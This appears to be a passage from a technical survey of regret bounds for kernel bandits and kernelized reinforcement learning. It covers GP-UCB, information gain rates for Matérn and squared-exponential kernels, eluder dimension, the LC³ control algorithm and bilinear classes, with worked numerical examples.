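It remains to bound the sum of the variances. A new observation at x_t increases the information gain by ½ log(1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t)/σ²). If k(x,x) is at most 1, every variance v lies between 0 and 1. Because the logarithm is concave, such a v is at most log(1 + v/σ²)/log(1 + 1/σ²). Summing over rounds gives

Σσ²_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ 2γ_n/log(1 + 1/σ²).

As with linear features, the agent eventually runs out of inputs it is very uncertain about, so for a fixed noise level the regret is of order β_n√(nγ_n).

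The width β_n depends on the assumptions about f. If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process and there are finitely many inputs, β_n² grows only logarithmically. If f is a fixed function with norm at most B, the proof needs a much larger width, because the agent chooses its inputs based on earlier noise. Srinivas and colleagues used β_t² = 2B² + 300γ_t log³(t/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) reduced the width to about B + √(2(γ_t + 1 + log(1/δ))) for noise of scale 1. With B = 1, γ_t = 10, t = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β_t falls from about 1,700 to 6.3. Both widths grow at least as fast as √γ_n, so for a fixed f the regret bound is of order γ_n√n instead of √(nγ_n).

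Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their experiments when they used one fifth of the β_t² that their theory prescribed for random functions. On temperature data from 46 sensors, GP-UCB did about as well as expected improvement, a popular heuristic that had no regret bound at the time.

### How fast information gain grows

The rates below hold as n grows with p, the number of input coordinates, fixed. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, proved that the last two rates are exact up to constant factors.

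| Kernel | Maximum information gain γ_n |
|---|---|
| linear, d features | d log n |
| squared exponential | (log n)^(p+1)/(log log n)^p |
| Matérn | n^(p/(2ν+p)) |

For the linear kernel, information gain is the dimension again, apart from the logarithm. For the other two, a finite number of features does most of the work. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, keep the D features with the largest eigenvalues. If the remaining features contribute at most v_D to the variance at any input, then γ_n is at most of order

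D log n + nv_D,

and one can choose D to make this as small as possible. They computed v_D by assuming that the functions φₘ are all bounded by a common constant. Janz and colleagues point out that, as far as they know, nobody has verified this for the Matérn or squared-exponential kernel.

Their own proof avoids the assumption by placing D points on an evenly spaced grid. For a Matérn kernel, a function that is zero at every grid point is at most of order D^(−ν/p) times its norm everywhere. The D kernel functions centered at the grid points therefore leave a residual variance of at most order D^(−2ν/p), and the effective dimension is at most of order D + nD^(−2ν/p). The two terms are equal at D = n^(p/(2ν+p)), which gives the rate in the table. For p = 2, ν = 2.5 and a million observations, D is about 52.

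The number of coordinates still matters. With p = 10 and n = 10^6, the squared-exponential rate in the table is about 2 × 10^8, ignoring constants. This is far more than n, so the slow growth of the logarithm does not help at this value of n.

### Regret bounds larger than the number of rounds

If no single choice can lose more than a constant, regret grows at most linearly in n, so a bound of γ_n√n is useful only when γ_n grows more slowly than √n. Srinivas and colleagues had a weaker rate for Matérn kernels, with p(p+1) in place of p. For a fixed f and a Matérn kernel, their bound is sublinear only if 2ν > p(p+1), although they wrote that their results guarantee sublinear regret in any dimension. At ν = 2.5, the bound is vacuous for two or more coordinates. The rate of Vakili and colleagues weakens the condition to 2ν > p, which allows up to four coordinates at ν = 2.5.

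Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, removed the condition by increasing the ridge penalty. Let ρ be the penalty, which no longer has to equal the noise variance. A larger ρ lowers the information gain to order (n/ρ)^(p/(2ν+p)), but it also biases the estimate toward zero. Up to logarithms, and for fixed B, the regret is of order

γ_n(ρ)√n + √(ργ_n(ρ)n).

The two terms are equal when ρ = γ_n(ρ). Earlier analyses treated the penalty as a small constant, but here it must grow with n. In the example with p = 2, ν = 2.5 and a million rounds, it reaches about 22. With this choice of ρ, the regret is n^((ν+2p)/(2ν+2p)), which is sublinear for every ν and p.

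The next table gives the power of n in each regret bound for ν = 2.5, ignoring logarithms. A bound with a power of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

| Regret bound | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, Srinivas and colleagues | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| GP-UCB, with the rate of Vakili and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GP-UCB, Whitehouse and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| √(nγ_n) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

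Other algorithms achieve the bound in the last row. The first was SupKernelUCB, which Michal Valko and colleagues published in 2013. It divides its data into batches so that the inputs in each batch don't depend on that batch's noise, which makes narrower confidence intervals valid. However, it is more cumbersome to compute than GP-UCB.

No algorithm can guarantee regret much better than √(nγ_n) for functions in an RKHS. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded domain, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(nγ_n/log n). When the effective dimension d_n is at least 4, they construct a function f with a peak of height σ√(d_n/n)/4 at one of many inputs. Averaged over the peak's possible locations, the squared value of f at any input is at most σ²/(16n). After n rounds,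 the observations therefore look almost the same as if f were zero, and the agent's regret is at least σ√(nd_n)/16 on average.

It is not known whether GP-UCB itself can achieve √(nγ_n) regret for a fixed f. In *Open Problem* (2021), Sattar Vakili, Jonathan Scarlett and Tara Javidi asked whether the factor √γ_n in its confidence width is necessary. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows that no width without this factor can be valid for all kernels. The proof uses a kernel for functions that are linear in one coordinate and smooth and periodic in another. The learner sets the linear coordinate of each input based on earlier noise, so that the errors accumulate in the estimated slope. For a fixed noise level and penalty, the estimate at a point fixed in advance is then wrong by at least a constant times √γ_n posterior standard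 deviations, with probability at least 6/11. The question is still open for Matérn and squared-exponential kernels on their own. GP-UCB also doesn't choose its inputs to maximize its errors, so its regret may be lower than an analysis based on such widths can show.

### Letting the number of features grow

A kernel's appeal for misspecified problems is easiest to see with a linear learner that may add features over time. Suppose the best fit with d features has an error of ε = d^(−s), so that a larger s means faster improvement. By Lattimore and colleagues' bound for noisy rewards, the regret over n rounds is then of order

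√(dn) + n√d·d^(−s),

up to logarithms. More features increase the first term. For s above 1/2 they reduce the second, and the two are equal at d = n^(1/(2s)), which gives a regret of n^(1/2+1/(4s)).

If the approximation error entered without the factor √d, the second term would be n·d^(−s). The two terms would then balance at d = n^(1/(2s+1)), giving a regret of n^((s+1)/(2s+1)). For s = 1, the regret is n^(3/4) with the factor and n^(2/3) without it.

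| s = 1, ignoring constants | With √d | Without √d |
|---|---|---|
| Features after a million rounds | 1,000 | 100 |
| Approximation error ε | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average regret per round | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| Rounds until the average regret is 0.001 | 10^12 | 10^9 |

In both cases the approximation error vanishes as data accumulate, but learning is slower. A learner that stayed with 100 features and an error of 0.01 could only guarantee an average regret of about ε√d = 0.1, however long it ran. If 100 features fitted the rewards exactly, reaching an average regret of 0.001 would take about 10^8 rounds, a tenth of the number in the last column. The factor √d can also make the guarantee useless. When s is at most 1/2, the first rate is no better than n, while the second is sublinear for every positive s.

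Kernel methods achieve the second rate. In a Matérn RKHS, D grid points leave an error of order D^(−ν/p), so s = ν/p, and √(nγ_n) is exactly n^((s+1)/(2s+1)). Lee and Javidi (2025) show in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* that algorithms that fit polynomials to small regions achieve the same rate without a kernel, because these functions are smooth enough for polynomials to approximate them well locally.

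The factor √d disappears because, in an RKHS, the part of f that the first D features miss is a function of bounded norm, and the learner continues to fit it with the later features. In the examples behind ε√d, by contrast, the learner learns nothing from measuring some actions about how the others deviate from the linear model.

The guarantee therefore assumes realizability, meaning that f lies in the RKHS and has norm at most B. For most common kernels, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired, so the assumption is less restrictive than it may seem. But a close approximation can require a very large norm, and the regret bound grows with B. A function that changes sharply over short distances can therefore have a tiny approximation error and still be slow to learn. The bounds also do not cover how errors are amplified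 when f lies outside the RKHS, or when errors can carry over from one step to the next.

### Eluder dimension

Eluder dimension, which several of the bounds for general function classes use, is closely related to information gain. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced it in 2013. Fix a tolerance α. An input x is α-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₘ if any two functions f and g in the class that nearly agree on them, in the sense that

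Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ≤ α²,

also differ by at most α at x. Otherwise x is α-independent, and a learner who knows the earlier values to that accuracy can still be surprised at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is α′-independent of the ones before it, for some fixed α′ ≥ α.

For an RKHS ball, such a surprise requires new information. Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, consider all functions with norm at most B. The difference h between two of them has norm at most 2B. Set λ = (α/(2B))² and suppose h satisfies the condition on the earlier inputs. Then

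Σh(xᵢ)² + λ‖h‖² ≤ 2α².

This implies that h(x)² is at most 2α²σₘ²(x)/λ, where σₘ²(x) is the posterior variance at x with noise variance λ. So |h(x)| can exceed α only if the posterior variance is more than λ/2, in which case observing x adds more than ½ log(3/2) ≈ 0.20 to the information gain. The same holds for any larger tolerance α′. Conversely, an input that adds more than ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 is always α-independent.

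A sequence of surprising inputs can therefore last only as long as the maximum information gain averages at least 0.20 per observation. The *critical information gain* is the smallest number of observations at which this average falls to a chosen level, and *Bilinear Classes* uses it in place of dimension. Huang and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is less than the critical information gain for the level 0.20, and they prove a lower bound proportional to the critical information gain for a higher level. They describe the two quantities as equivalent up to constant factors, although their lower bound is weaker by a factor that grows with log(1/α).

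Outside an RKHS, eluder dimension can be much larger than one would expect from the number of features, d. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, study models that pass a linear function through a fixed curve, such as logistic models, which predict probabilities. They show that the eluder dimension of the models' expected excess losses can grow exponentially with the allowed length S of the weight vector if there are enough features. The exponent in their bound for logistic models is at most S/4,300, so the bound is large only when S is enormous. Counting only functions close to the true one reduces the dimension to order d, up to logarithmic factors.

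Huang and colleagues conjecture that, for function classes that resemble a solid region of a vector space, eluder dimension can't give sublinear regret unless the information gain is also sublinear.

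## Controlling an unknown nonlinear system: a bound without the dimension

In a bandit, a wrong prediction affects only one round. A robot that is learning how its own body moves has a harder problem, because an error in predicting its next position carries over into every later prediction. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, extended the information-gain analysis to this setting. They assume that the next state is

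x′ = W*φ(x,u) + noise,

where x is the current state, u is the control (the action), φ is a known feature map that may have infinitely many entries, and W* is an unknown matrix. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate. They call this model the kernelized nonlinear regulator. The agent knows what each state and control costs, and tries to keep the total cost over H steps low.

For example, the state of a pendulum with a motor at its pivot consists of an angle and a velocity, and gravity changes the velocity in proportion to the sine of the angle. If the features are the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the motor's torque, the state a short time later is linear in the features, so W* is a 2 × 4 matrix. The dynamics can be discontinuous, as long as some weighted sum of the features has the same jumps. If the features are only the state and control, and the costs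 are quadratic, the model reduces to the linear quadratic regulator.

### The LC³ algorithm

Kakade and colleagues' algorithm is LC³, short for Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control. Before each episode, it fits W to all the transitions so far by ridge regression with penalty λ. Call the result W̄, and let Σ be λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over those transitions. LC³ then forms a confidence ellipsoid, which contains every matrix W with

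‖(W − W̄)Σ^(1/2)‖² ≤ β.

Up to logarithmic terms, the radius β is of order σ² times the sum of the number of state coordinates and the information gained so far. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions of feature space that the data cover well and wide in the others.

Finally, LC³ considers every pairing of a policy with a matrix in the ellipsoid, picks the pair with the lowest predicted cost, and runs that policy for one episode. If the agent can't yet tell whether the motor can lift the pendulum in one push, it plans as if the motor can, and the attempt provides the missing data. As long as the ellipsoid contains W*, the predicted cost is at most the true cost of the best policy.

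This joint search is NP-hard in general. The theorem assumes an oracle that solves it exactly, so it bounds the number of episodes but not the computing time. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by planning in the best-fit model alone and adding a bonus to the reward wherever that model is uncertain. A large enough bonus keeps the plan optimistic, but the method's regret bound grows as the information gain to the power 3/2 instead of 1. A radio-controlled car using this method learned a parking maneuver in 20 trials.

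### The regret bound

Let K be the number of episodes, T = KH the total number of steps, and m the number of state coordinates. Let V be the largest mean square of an episode's total cost under any policy. The expected regret of LC³ is at most

20 √(γ_T(γ_T + m + log K + H)) × √(VHK).

Here γ_T is the information gain, averaged over the noise and defined without the usual factor of ½, under the method of choosing policies that makes it largest. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, V is at most H², and the regret is of order Hγ_T√T once γ_T exceeds m, log K and H.

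The bound depends explicitly on the number of state coordinates but not on the number of features. With d bounded features, γ_T is at most about d log T, and it can be much smaller than d if the features the agent encounters vary in only a few directions. In the worst case, the regret is of order √(d(d+m)H³K) for d + m ≥ H. *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also covers many other model classes, gives a bound of √(d²mH⁴K) for this class, which is larger by a factor of about √(mH) when d is much larger than m.

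These guarantees need a lot of data. With 200 features, four state coordinates and 50-step episodes, reducing the average regret to 10% of the largest possible cost takes about 2 × 10^8 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The bound improves when the best controller has a low cost, provided that the root mean square of every policy's total cost is at most a fixed multiple of its mean. For linear quadratic regulators with linear controllers, the multiple is √3. Under this condition, the leading term scales with the cost of the best policy instead of √V. If bad controllers have a cost of 100 per episode and the best has a cost of 1, the leading term can shrink by a factor of more than 50.

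### How the proof limits the cost of model error

The ordinary simulation lemma multiplies model errors by the largest value any state can have. In control problems that value can be infinite, since a badly steered system may run away. Kakade and colleagues prove a "self-bounding" version. For any policy and any matrix W,

true cost − cost predicted by W ≤ √(HV^π) × √(E Σ_h min{‖(W* − W)φ_h‖²/σ², 1}),

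where V^π is the mean square of the policy's total cost in the real system.

The first step of the proof compares two Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance δ apart. For any nonnegative function, the average under the first exceeds the average under the second by at most δ/σ times the function's root mean square under the first. A prediction that is off by 1% of the noise's standard deviation can therefore underestimate the remaining cost by at most 1% of its root mean square. The bound doesn't require smooth dynamics, because the noise blurs small differences between next states.

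The second step keeps the wrong model's costs out of the bound. It follows the real trajectory only until the model stops underestimating the remaining cost. Before that point, every prediction is below the true remaining cost, so the true costs bound it. The lemma bounds the error in only one direction, which is enough for an optimistic agent because its predicted cost never exceeds the optimal cost.

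Suppose H = 100 and the model is off by 0.001σ at every step. The bound is then 0.1√V^π, which is about 10 for a policy whose cost is close to 1 at every step and 0.5 for a policy whose root mean square total cost is 5.

The step from the lemma to the regret uses the ellipsoid, which contains both W* and the optimistic W. Their predictions at a feature vector φ therefore differ by at most 2√β √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). Since √β is proportional to σ, dividing by σ cancels the noise level. Less noise makes prediction errors increase the regret more, but it also makes them easier to detect. The terms φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, capped at 1 per episode, add up to at most 2γ_T, as in the bandit proof. The radius contributes another factor of about √γ_T, so the regret is linear in γ_T, as it is for GP-UCB with a fixed function.

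### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the kernel is known and that some W* reproduces the true average dynamics exactly, so it does not cover misspecification. Suppose an engineer leaves the sine out of the pendulum's features and the model uses the angle itself instead. The error is small near upright, only 0.02 at half a radian, but it grows to 0.57 at a quarter turn. An agent that has practiced near upright will have a narrow ellipsoid around a matrix that is badly wrong elsewhere, and its plans may no longer be optimistic.

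For linear systems, *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) does allow an error in the assumed basis of the dynamics. This error adds a term to the regret bound that grows linearly with time, with a coefficient that shrinks as the error does.

The bound also depends on the size of W*. Kakade and colleagues point out that this dependence is only logarithmic, which is true for a fixed number of features. But they set λ to σ²/‖W*‖², and for a Matérn kernel the rate for the information gain γ_T grows as a power of 1/λ. With ν = 2.5 and two input coordinates in a bounded region, making ‖W*‖ ten times larger multiplies that rate by 3.7.

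### Experiments with random and physical features

The 2020 experiments used Thompson sampling instead of LC³ as analyzed. Thompson sampling draws a single W at random from a Gaussian around the best fit and plans for that model. The planner was MPPI, a sampling-based method. Six standard tasks used random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency whose inner products approximate a smooth kernel. The table gives rewards for these tasks after 200,000 steps, averaged over four random seeds.

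| Task | LC³ variant | Rank among 11 | MPPI with the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Acrobot | 95.4 | 1 | 177.8 |
| Cart-pole | 199.7 | 2 | 199.8 |
| Mountain car | 27.3 | 2 | 24.9 |
| Reacher | −4.1 | 1 | −2.4 |
| Hopper | −1,016.5 | 7 | 2,995.7 |

The good results on the inverted pendulum and Reacher provide little evidence about optimism or exploration, because the researchers set the randomness in the sampled model to zero, so the agent planned with its best fit. A small maze is a better test. It has 25 positions and four moves, and one feature for each of the 100 combinations represents the dynamics exactly. With the best setting, the agent always reached the goal within 50 episodes, and it first did so after 25 on average. Neither a random walk nor PETS-CEM, a model-based method that tracks its uncertainty but doesn't use it to guide exploration,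 ever reached the goal.

Hopper is a one-legged robot whose foot repeatedly hits the ground, so its velocity changes abruptly. Adding more random features did not reduce the prediction error much.

In the last task, a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties and hold it in place. The researchers compared three kinds of features on this task.

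| Features | Relative prediction error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 random Fourier features | 0.22 | no progress |
| Top layers of a neural network trained on 30 good trajectories | 0.41 | little progress |
| Predictions of six simulators, each with a different guess about the ball | 0.09 | success within 10 attempts |

With a single simulator picked at random, the hand reached the ball but couldn't grasp it. LC³ succeeded by learning how to combine all six. The test favored these features because the "real" hand was also simulated in MuJoCo, the same physics engine, and only the ball's properties differed from those in the six simulators.

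These results suggest that a kernel should reflect the physics of the system, such as where contacts occur, and that generic flexibility is a poor substitute. Information gain alone can't guide the choice of kernel, because it depends on the kernel, the noise and the inputs, but not on whether the kernel fits the true dynamics. It can therefore be small for a kernel that fits them badly. Prediction error on new data is a better guide. Kakade and colleagues left open the problem of learning good features.

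### Earlier bounds for kernelized MDPs

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, had already proved regret bounds for dynamics in a known RKHS. Their agent must also learn the rewards. For short episodes, its regret over T steps is of order

(γ_R + Lγ_P)√T,

where γ_R and γ_P are the information gains for the rewards and the transitions. L limits how much the optimal future value can change when the average next state moves by one unit, and the algorithm needs an upper bound on it in advance. The analysis also assumes a bounded state space. Kakade and colleagues need no such L, because the Gaussian noise limits the effect of small prediction errors.

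For an ordinary table of S states and A actions, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound becomes HSA√T. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, as they are here, the best achievable regret is of order √(HSAT). With 100 states, 10 actions and 10-step episodes, their bound is about 100 times too large. They used information gain because the eluder dimension of an RKHS can be infinite. Huang and colleagues later showed that, at a fixed tolerance, this dimension is finite whenever the information gain grows slowly enough.

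### States without a boundary

Gaussian noise can push a system arbitrarily far. For a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, observations at very distant states are almost unrelated, so on an unbounded space the maximum information gain γ_T after T steps is (T/2) log(1 + 1/σ²) when k(x,x) = 1. A regret bound of order γ_T√T then grows as T^1.5, which is too fast to guarantee anything. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) note in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* that this is why Kakade and colleagues could give explicit rates only for finitely many features.

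This gap looks easy to close for a fixed function if the kernel and the controls are bounded. When k(x,x) is at most 1, a function with RKHS norm B never exceeds B, so the next state is always a bounded vector plus noise, and the largest noise in T steps grows only as √log T. But a random draw from a Gaussian process has no such limit, and Flynn and colleagues solve this case.

The argument bounds each state in an episode using the previous one. If the current state lies within a distance R of the origin, the next state's distance from the origin is at most the largest magnitude of the dynamics within that region, plus noise. For a Gaussian process, this largest magnitude grows only as √log R. Increasing R from 10 to 1,000 raises √log R by 73%, so the bound doesn't grow rapidly from step to step. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, every state stays within a distance of order √(p log T) of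 the origin, where p is the number of state and control coordinates.

Before each episode, the algorithm draws a complete model of the dynamics from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. Given the data so far, the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution. So the optimal value equals, on average, the value the drawn model predicts for its own policy, and the regret is the average gap between that prediction and the policy's true value. Flynn and colleagues bound this gap directly, without a confidence set that must hold for every function in an RKHS ball. This removes a factor of √γ_T and gives regret of order H√(γ_T T), up to logarithms. An earlier bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan for Gaussian-process priors had a factor exponential in the information gain of a single episode.

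The table compares the powers of T for two state coordinates and two control coordinates, ignoring logarithms and assuming the states stay in a slowly growing region.

| Kernel | γ_T√T | √(γ_T T) |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| squared exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rates in the first column hold for every fixed function of bounded norm, while those in the second hold on average over dynamics drawn from the agent's own prior. Flynn and colleagues leave open whether posterior sampling achieves the second column's rates in the worst case. In their simulations of a navigation task, regret grew at close to the predicted rates, and more slowly for smoother kernels. But Bayesian regret assumes that the prior is correct, so these simulations don't test what happens when the kernel is wrong.

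*No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues, 2025) models rewards and transitions jointly, so data about one can improve predictions of the other. Its bound has the same dependence on γ_T, but requires deterministic transitions and value functions with bounded first and second derivatives. In the experiments, the algorithm learned faster with a squared-exponential kernel in smooth environments. It did better with rougher Matérn kernels in navigation tasks with sparse rewards, even though information gain grows faster for Matérn kernels.

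## Bilinear classes: the claim that non-parametric bounds can help

The information-gain bounds for bandits and for control come from separate analyses, each for one model. In *Bilinear Classes*, Du and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for a large family of reinforcement learning problems and gave misspecification as one reason for wanting them. They wrote that performance bounds in reinforcement learning do not degrade gracefully with approximation error, and cited the lower bound based on a tree with one rewarding leaf. They suggested that the non-parametric regime "may provide additional flexibility to avoid the catastrophic quality degradation".

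The introduction offers this suggestion as motivation, but no theorem in the paper tests it. Every result assumes realizability, because the definition of a bilinear class requires the class to contain Q* exactly. The paper also acknowledges that two models without error amplification fall outside its framework. One is a deterministic system with a linear Q*, and the other groups state-action pairs with equal Q* values. The paper does prove that the sample complexity can stay finite when the number of features is infinite. This supports the claim indirectly, since a class with infinitely many features is more likely to contain the truth.

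### What makes a class bilinear

A hypothesis f is a candidate value function, or a candidate model from which the agent can compute one. Each hypothesis has a Q-function Q_f, a value function V_f and a greedy policy π_f. The true hypothesis is f*. In a bilinear class, each hypothesis also has two vectors, X_h(f) and W_h(f), at every step h, possibly with infinitely many entries. Roughly, X_h(f) describes where π_f takes the agent, and W_h(f) describes how f is wrong.

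These vectors must limit the average Bellman error of f along its own policy:

|E[Q_f(s_h,a_h) − r_h − V_f(s_{h+1})]| ≤ |(W_h(f) − W_h(f*))·X_h(f)|.

They must also allow the agent to test every hypothesis g on the data from a single policy π_f. For this there must be a discrepancy function ℓ, which the agent can compute from a recorded step, with

|E[ℓ(g)]| = |(W_h(g) − W_h(f*))·X_h(f)| for every g.

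The agent needs to know ℓ, but not W or X.

In a linear MDP, r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′). A hypothesis is a list of weight vectors θ_h, one for each step. Backing up the values for step h+1 gives another linear function, φ(s,a)·θ̄_h, with

θ̄_h = w + Σ μ(s′) max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)·θ_{h+1}.

Take the Bellman error as ℓ. Its average under π_f is then

E[φ(s_h,a_h)]·(θ_h − θ̄_h).

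So X_h(f) is the average feature vector that π_f encounters at step h, and W_h(g) is θ_h − θ̄_h, which is zero for the true hypothesis. Suppose there are two features and W_h(g) = (0.3, −0.3). The average error is 0.24 on data from a policy with average features (0.9, 0.1), but zero on data from a policy with average features (0.5, 0.5), because the errors cancel.

The family includes linear Bellman complete classes and problems where both Q* and V* are linear. A generalized version covers the control model behind LC³, by Kakade and colleagues. The member that best supports the 2021 claim is what the paper calls the low occupancy complexity model. In this model, the probability that a policy visits a state-action pair is linear in some features, which the agent need not know. The function class can be anything that contains Q*, including a set of neural networks. The bilinear structure comes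 from the environment, so enlarging the class can't destroy it. If the class F is finite, enlarging it increases the number of samples needed only through log|F|.

### BiLin-UCB

The paper's algorithm, BiLin-UCB, runs for T rounds. In each round, it takes the hypotheses consistent with all earlier data and picks the one that predicts the highest value from the initial state. It then runs that hypothesis's greedy policy to collect m new records for each step. At the end, it returns the best policy it has run.

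Let η be the largest sampling error in any average discrepancy estimated from m records. A hypothesis is consistent if, at every step, the squares of its estimated average discrepancies over the earlier rounds add up to at most Tη². By realizability, the class contains the true hypothesis, which is always consistent because its true averages are zero. The chosen hypothesis therefore predicts a value of at least V*, and the loss of its policy is at most the sum of its average Bellman errors over the H steps.

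It remains to show that these errors are small in at least one round. Fix a step, and let x_t be the vector X of the hypothesis chosen in round t, and u its difference from the truth in W. Because the hypothesis passed the test,

Σ(u·x_j)² ≤ 4Tη², summed over the earlier rounds j.

Let B be the largest length of any W, and let M_t be λI plus the sum of x_jx_jᵀ over the earlier rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

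(u·x_t)² ≤ (4λB² + 4Tη²) × x_tᵀM_t⁻¹x_t.

Each round multiplies the determinant of M_t by 1 + x_tᵀM_t⁻¹x_t, so, as in the bandit proofs, the logarithms of these factors add up to an information gain. Let γ_T(λ) be its maximum, summed over the H steps and defined without the usual factor of ½. In some round, the logarithms for all steps together are at most γ_T(λ)/T. If T is at least γ_T(λ), then x_tᵀM_t⁻¹x_t is at most e − 1 ≈ 1.72 at every step of that round. With λ = η²/B², the policy from that round loses at most about

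2.6Hη√(T+1).

The argument never counts features. It needs only a T that is at least as large as the information gain from T rounds.

### Critical information gain

Du and colleagues call the smallest such T the critical information gain:

γ̃(λ) = the smallest k for which γ_k(λ) ≤ k.

At this point the average gain per round has fallen to 1. By the paper's main theorem, BiLin-UCB, run for γ̃(η²/B²) rounds, uses at most mHγ̃ trajectories and, with high probability, finds a policy whose loss is of order Hη√γ̃, up to logarithmic factors.

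"Bilinear Classes" compares the critical information gain to the critical radius in non-parametric statistics. In regression with n observations and noise of scale σ, the critical radius is the smallest δ for which the largest correlation between standardized noise and any function of size δ is, on average, at most δ²/(2σ). For d linear features, this correlation is about δ√(d/n), so δ is about 2σ√(d/n), and δ² is of the order d/n familiar from ordinary regression. Both quantities mark the point where a measure of complexity stops exceeding a limit. The critical radius is an error for a given number of observations, while the critical information gain is a number of rounds for a given λ.

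For d linear features of length at most 1 and a single step, the maximum information gain is

γ_k(λ) = d ln(1 + k/(dλ))

when k is a multiple of d. The agent attains it by dividing its observations evenly among d perpendicular directions. Setting this equal to k gives the critical information gain. With d = 100 it is about 650 for λ = 0.01 and 1,170 for λ = 0.0001, so reducing λ a hundredfold doesn't even double it. The paper's general bound for this case is 3d ln(1 + 3/λ), rounded up.

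For a Matérn kernel with p input coordinates, γ_k(λ) is of order (k/λ)^(p/(2ν+p)), and the critical information gain is of order λ^(−p/(2ν)). With p = 2 and ν = 2.5, this is about 40 for λ = 0.0001 and 250 for λ = 0.000001, ignoring constants. There may also be no such k, because on the unbounded state spaces that Flynn and colleagues study, every observation can add about ln(1 + 1/λ) to the information gain, and the average gain per observation then never falls to 1 for λ below 0.58.

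### Sampling error with infinitely many features

The theorem still requires a bound on the sampling error η. The standard proof checks each point of a fine grid over all weight vectors, but the size of that grid is exponential in the dimension. Du and colleagues instead use a grid on a smaller space, the span of the feature vectors of selected inputs. They select inputs one at a time, always taking the one whose feature vector the earlier selections cover least. By the same determinant argument, after about γ̃ selections no input is poorly covered. Two weight vectors that nearly agree on the selected inputs then make nearly the same prediction on every input, so the smaller grid is enough.

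For linear Bellman complete classes, the resulting loss is of order

H²√(γ̃_X γ̃_Φ/m),

up to logarithms. Here γ̃_Φ is the critical information gain of the individual features at λ of order 1/m, and γ̃_X is that of the policies' average features, at a larger λ. With d features, getting within α of the optimum takes of order d³H⁶/α² trajectories. For d = 20, H = 10 and α = 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, this is 8 × 10^9. By the paper's own comparison, the algorithms of Jin and colleagues and of Zanette and colleagues need three fewer factors of H. BiLin-UCB also has to search the whole class in every round, and the paper gives no efficient way to do this.

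Both critical information gains depend on m, so an infinite-dimensional kernel slows learning. For the Matérn kernel with p = 2 and ν = 2.5, γ̃_Φ grows as m^0.4 and γ̃_X as m^0.24. The loss then falls only as m^(−0.18), while the number of trajectories grows as m^1.24. Halving the loss therefore takes about 120 times as many trajectories, compared with four times for a fixed number of features. When 2ν is at most p, γ̃_Φ grows at least as fast as m and the guarantee is vacuous.

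### A small norm is not enough

Kernel methods limit the norm of the weights, but an appendix to *Bilinear Classes* shows that a small norm does not by itself make learning efficient. The counterexample is another binary tree with a single reward. Every state-action pair now has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The hypotheses are the functions that equal 1 at a single pair and 0 elsewhere.

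All features and weights have length 1. Wherever the reward is, Q* at each level is exactly one of these functions, because only one pair per level lies on the path to the reward. The class is also Bellman complete, because backing up a function that equals 1 at one pair gives the function that equals 1 at the pair leading to it. So the misspecification error and the inherent Bellman error are both zero. Yet the features contain no information about where the reward is, and any algorithm that gets within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9 needs on the order of 2^H samples.

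Only the information gain reflects the difficulty. The features are all perpendicular to each other, so each new pair adds ln(1 + 1/λ) to the gain until the agent has tried them all. For H = 30 and λ below 0.58, the critical information gain is more than a billion.

In contextual bandits, where the agent sees a context and then makes a single choice, a bounded norm permits efficient learning when there are few actions. An agent with two actions can choose at random and try each half the time in every context. But over 30 steps, random choices follow any particular path with a probability of only about one in a billion.

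The example also shows a limit of flexibility. Giving every state-action pair its own feature produces the most flexible linear class possible and removes misspecification from any finite problem, but observations of one pair then give no information about any other.

### Optimistic value iteration with kernels

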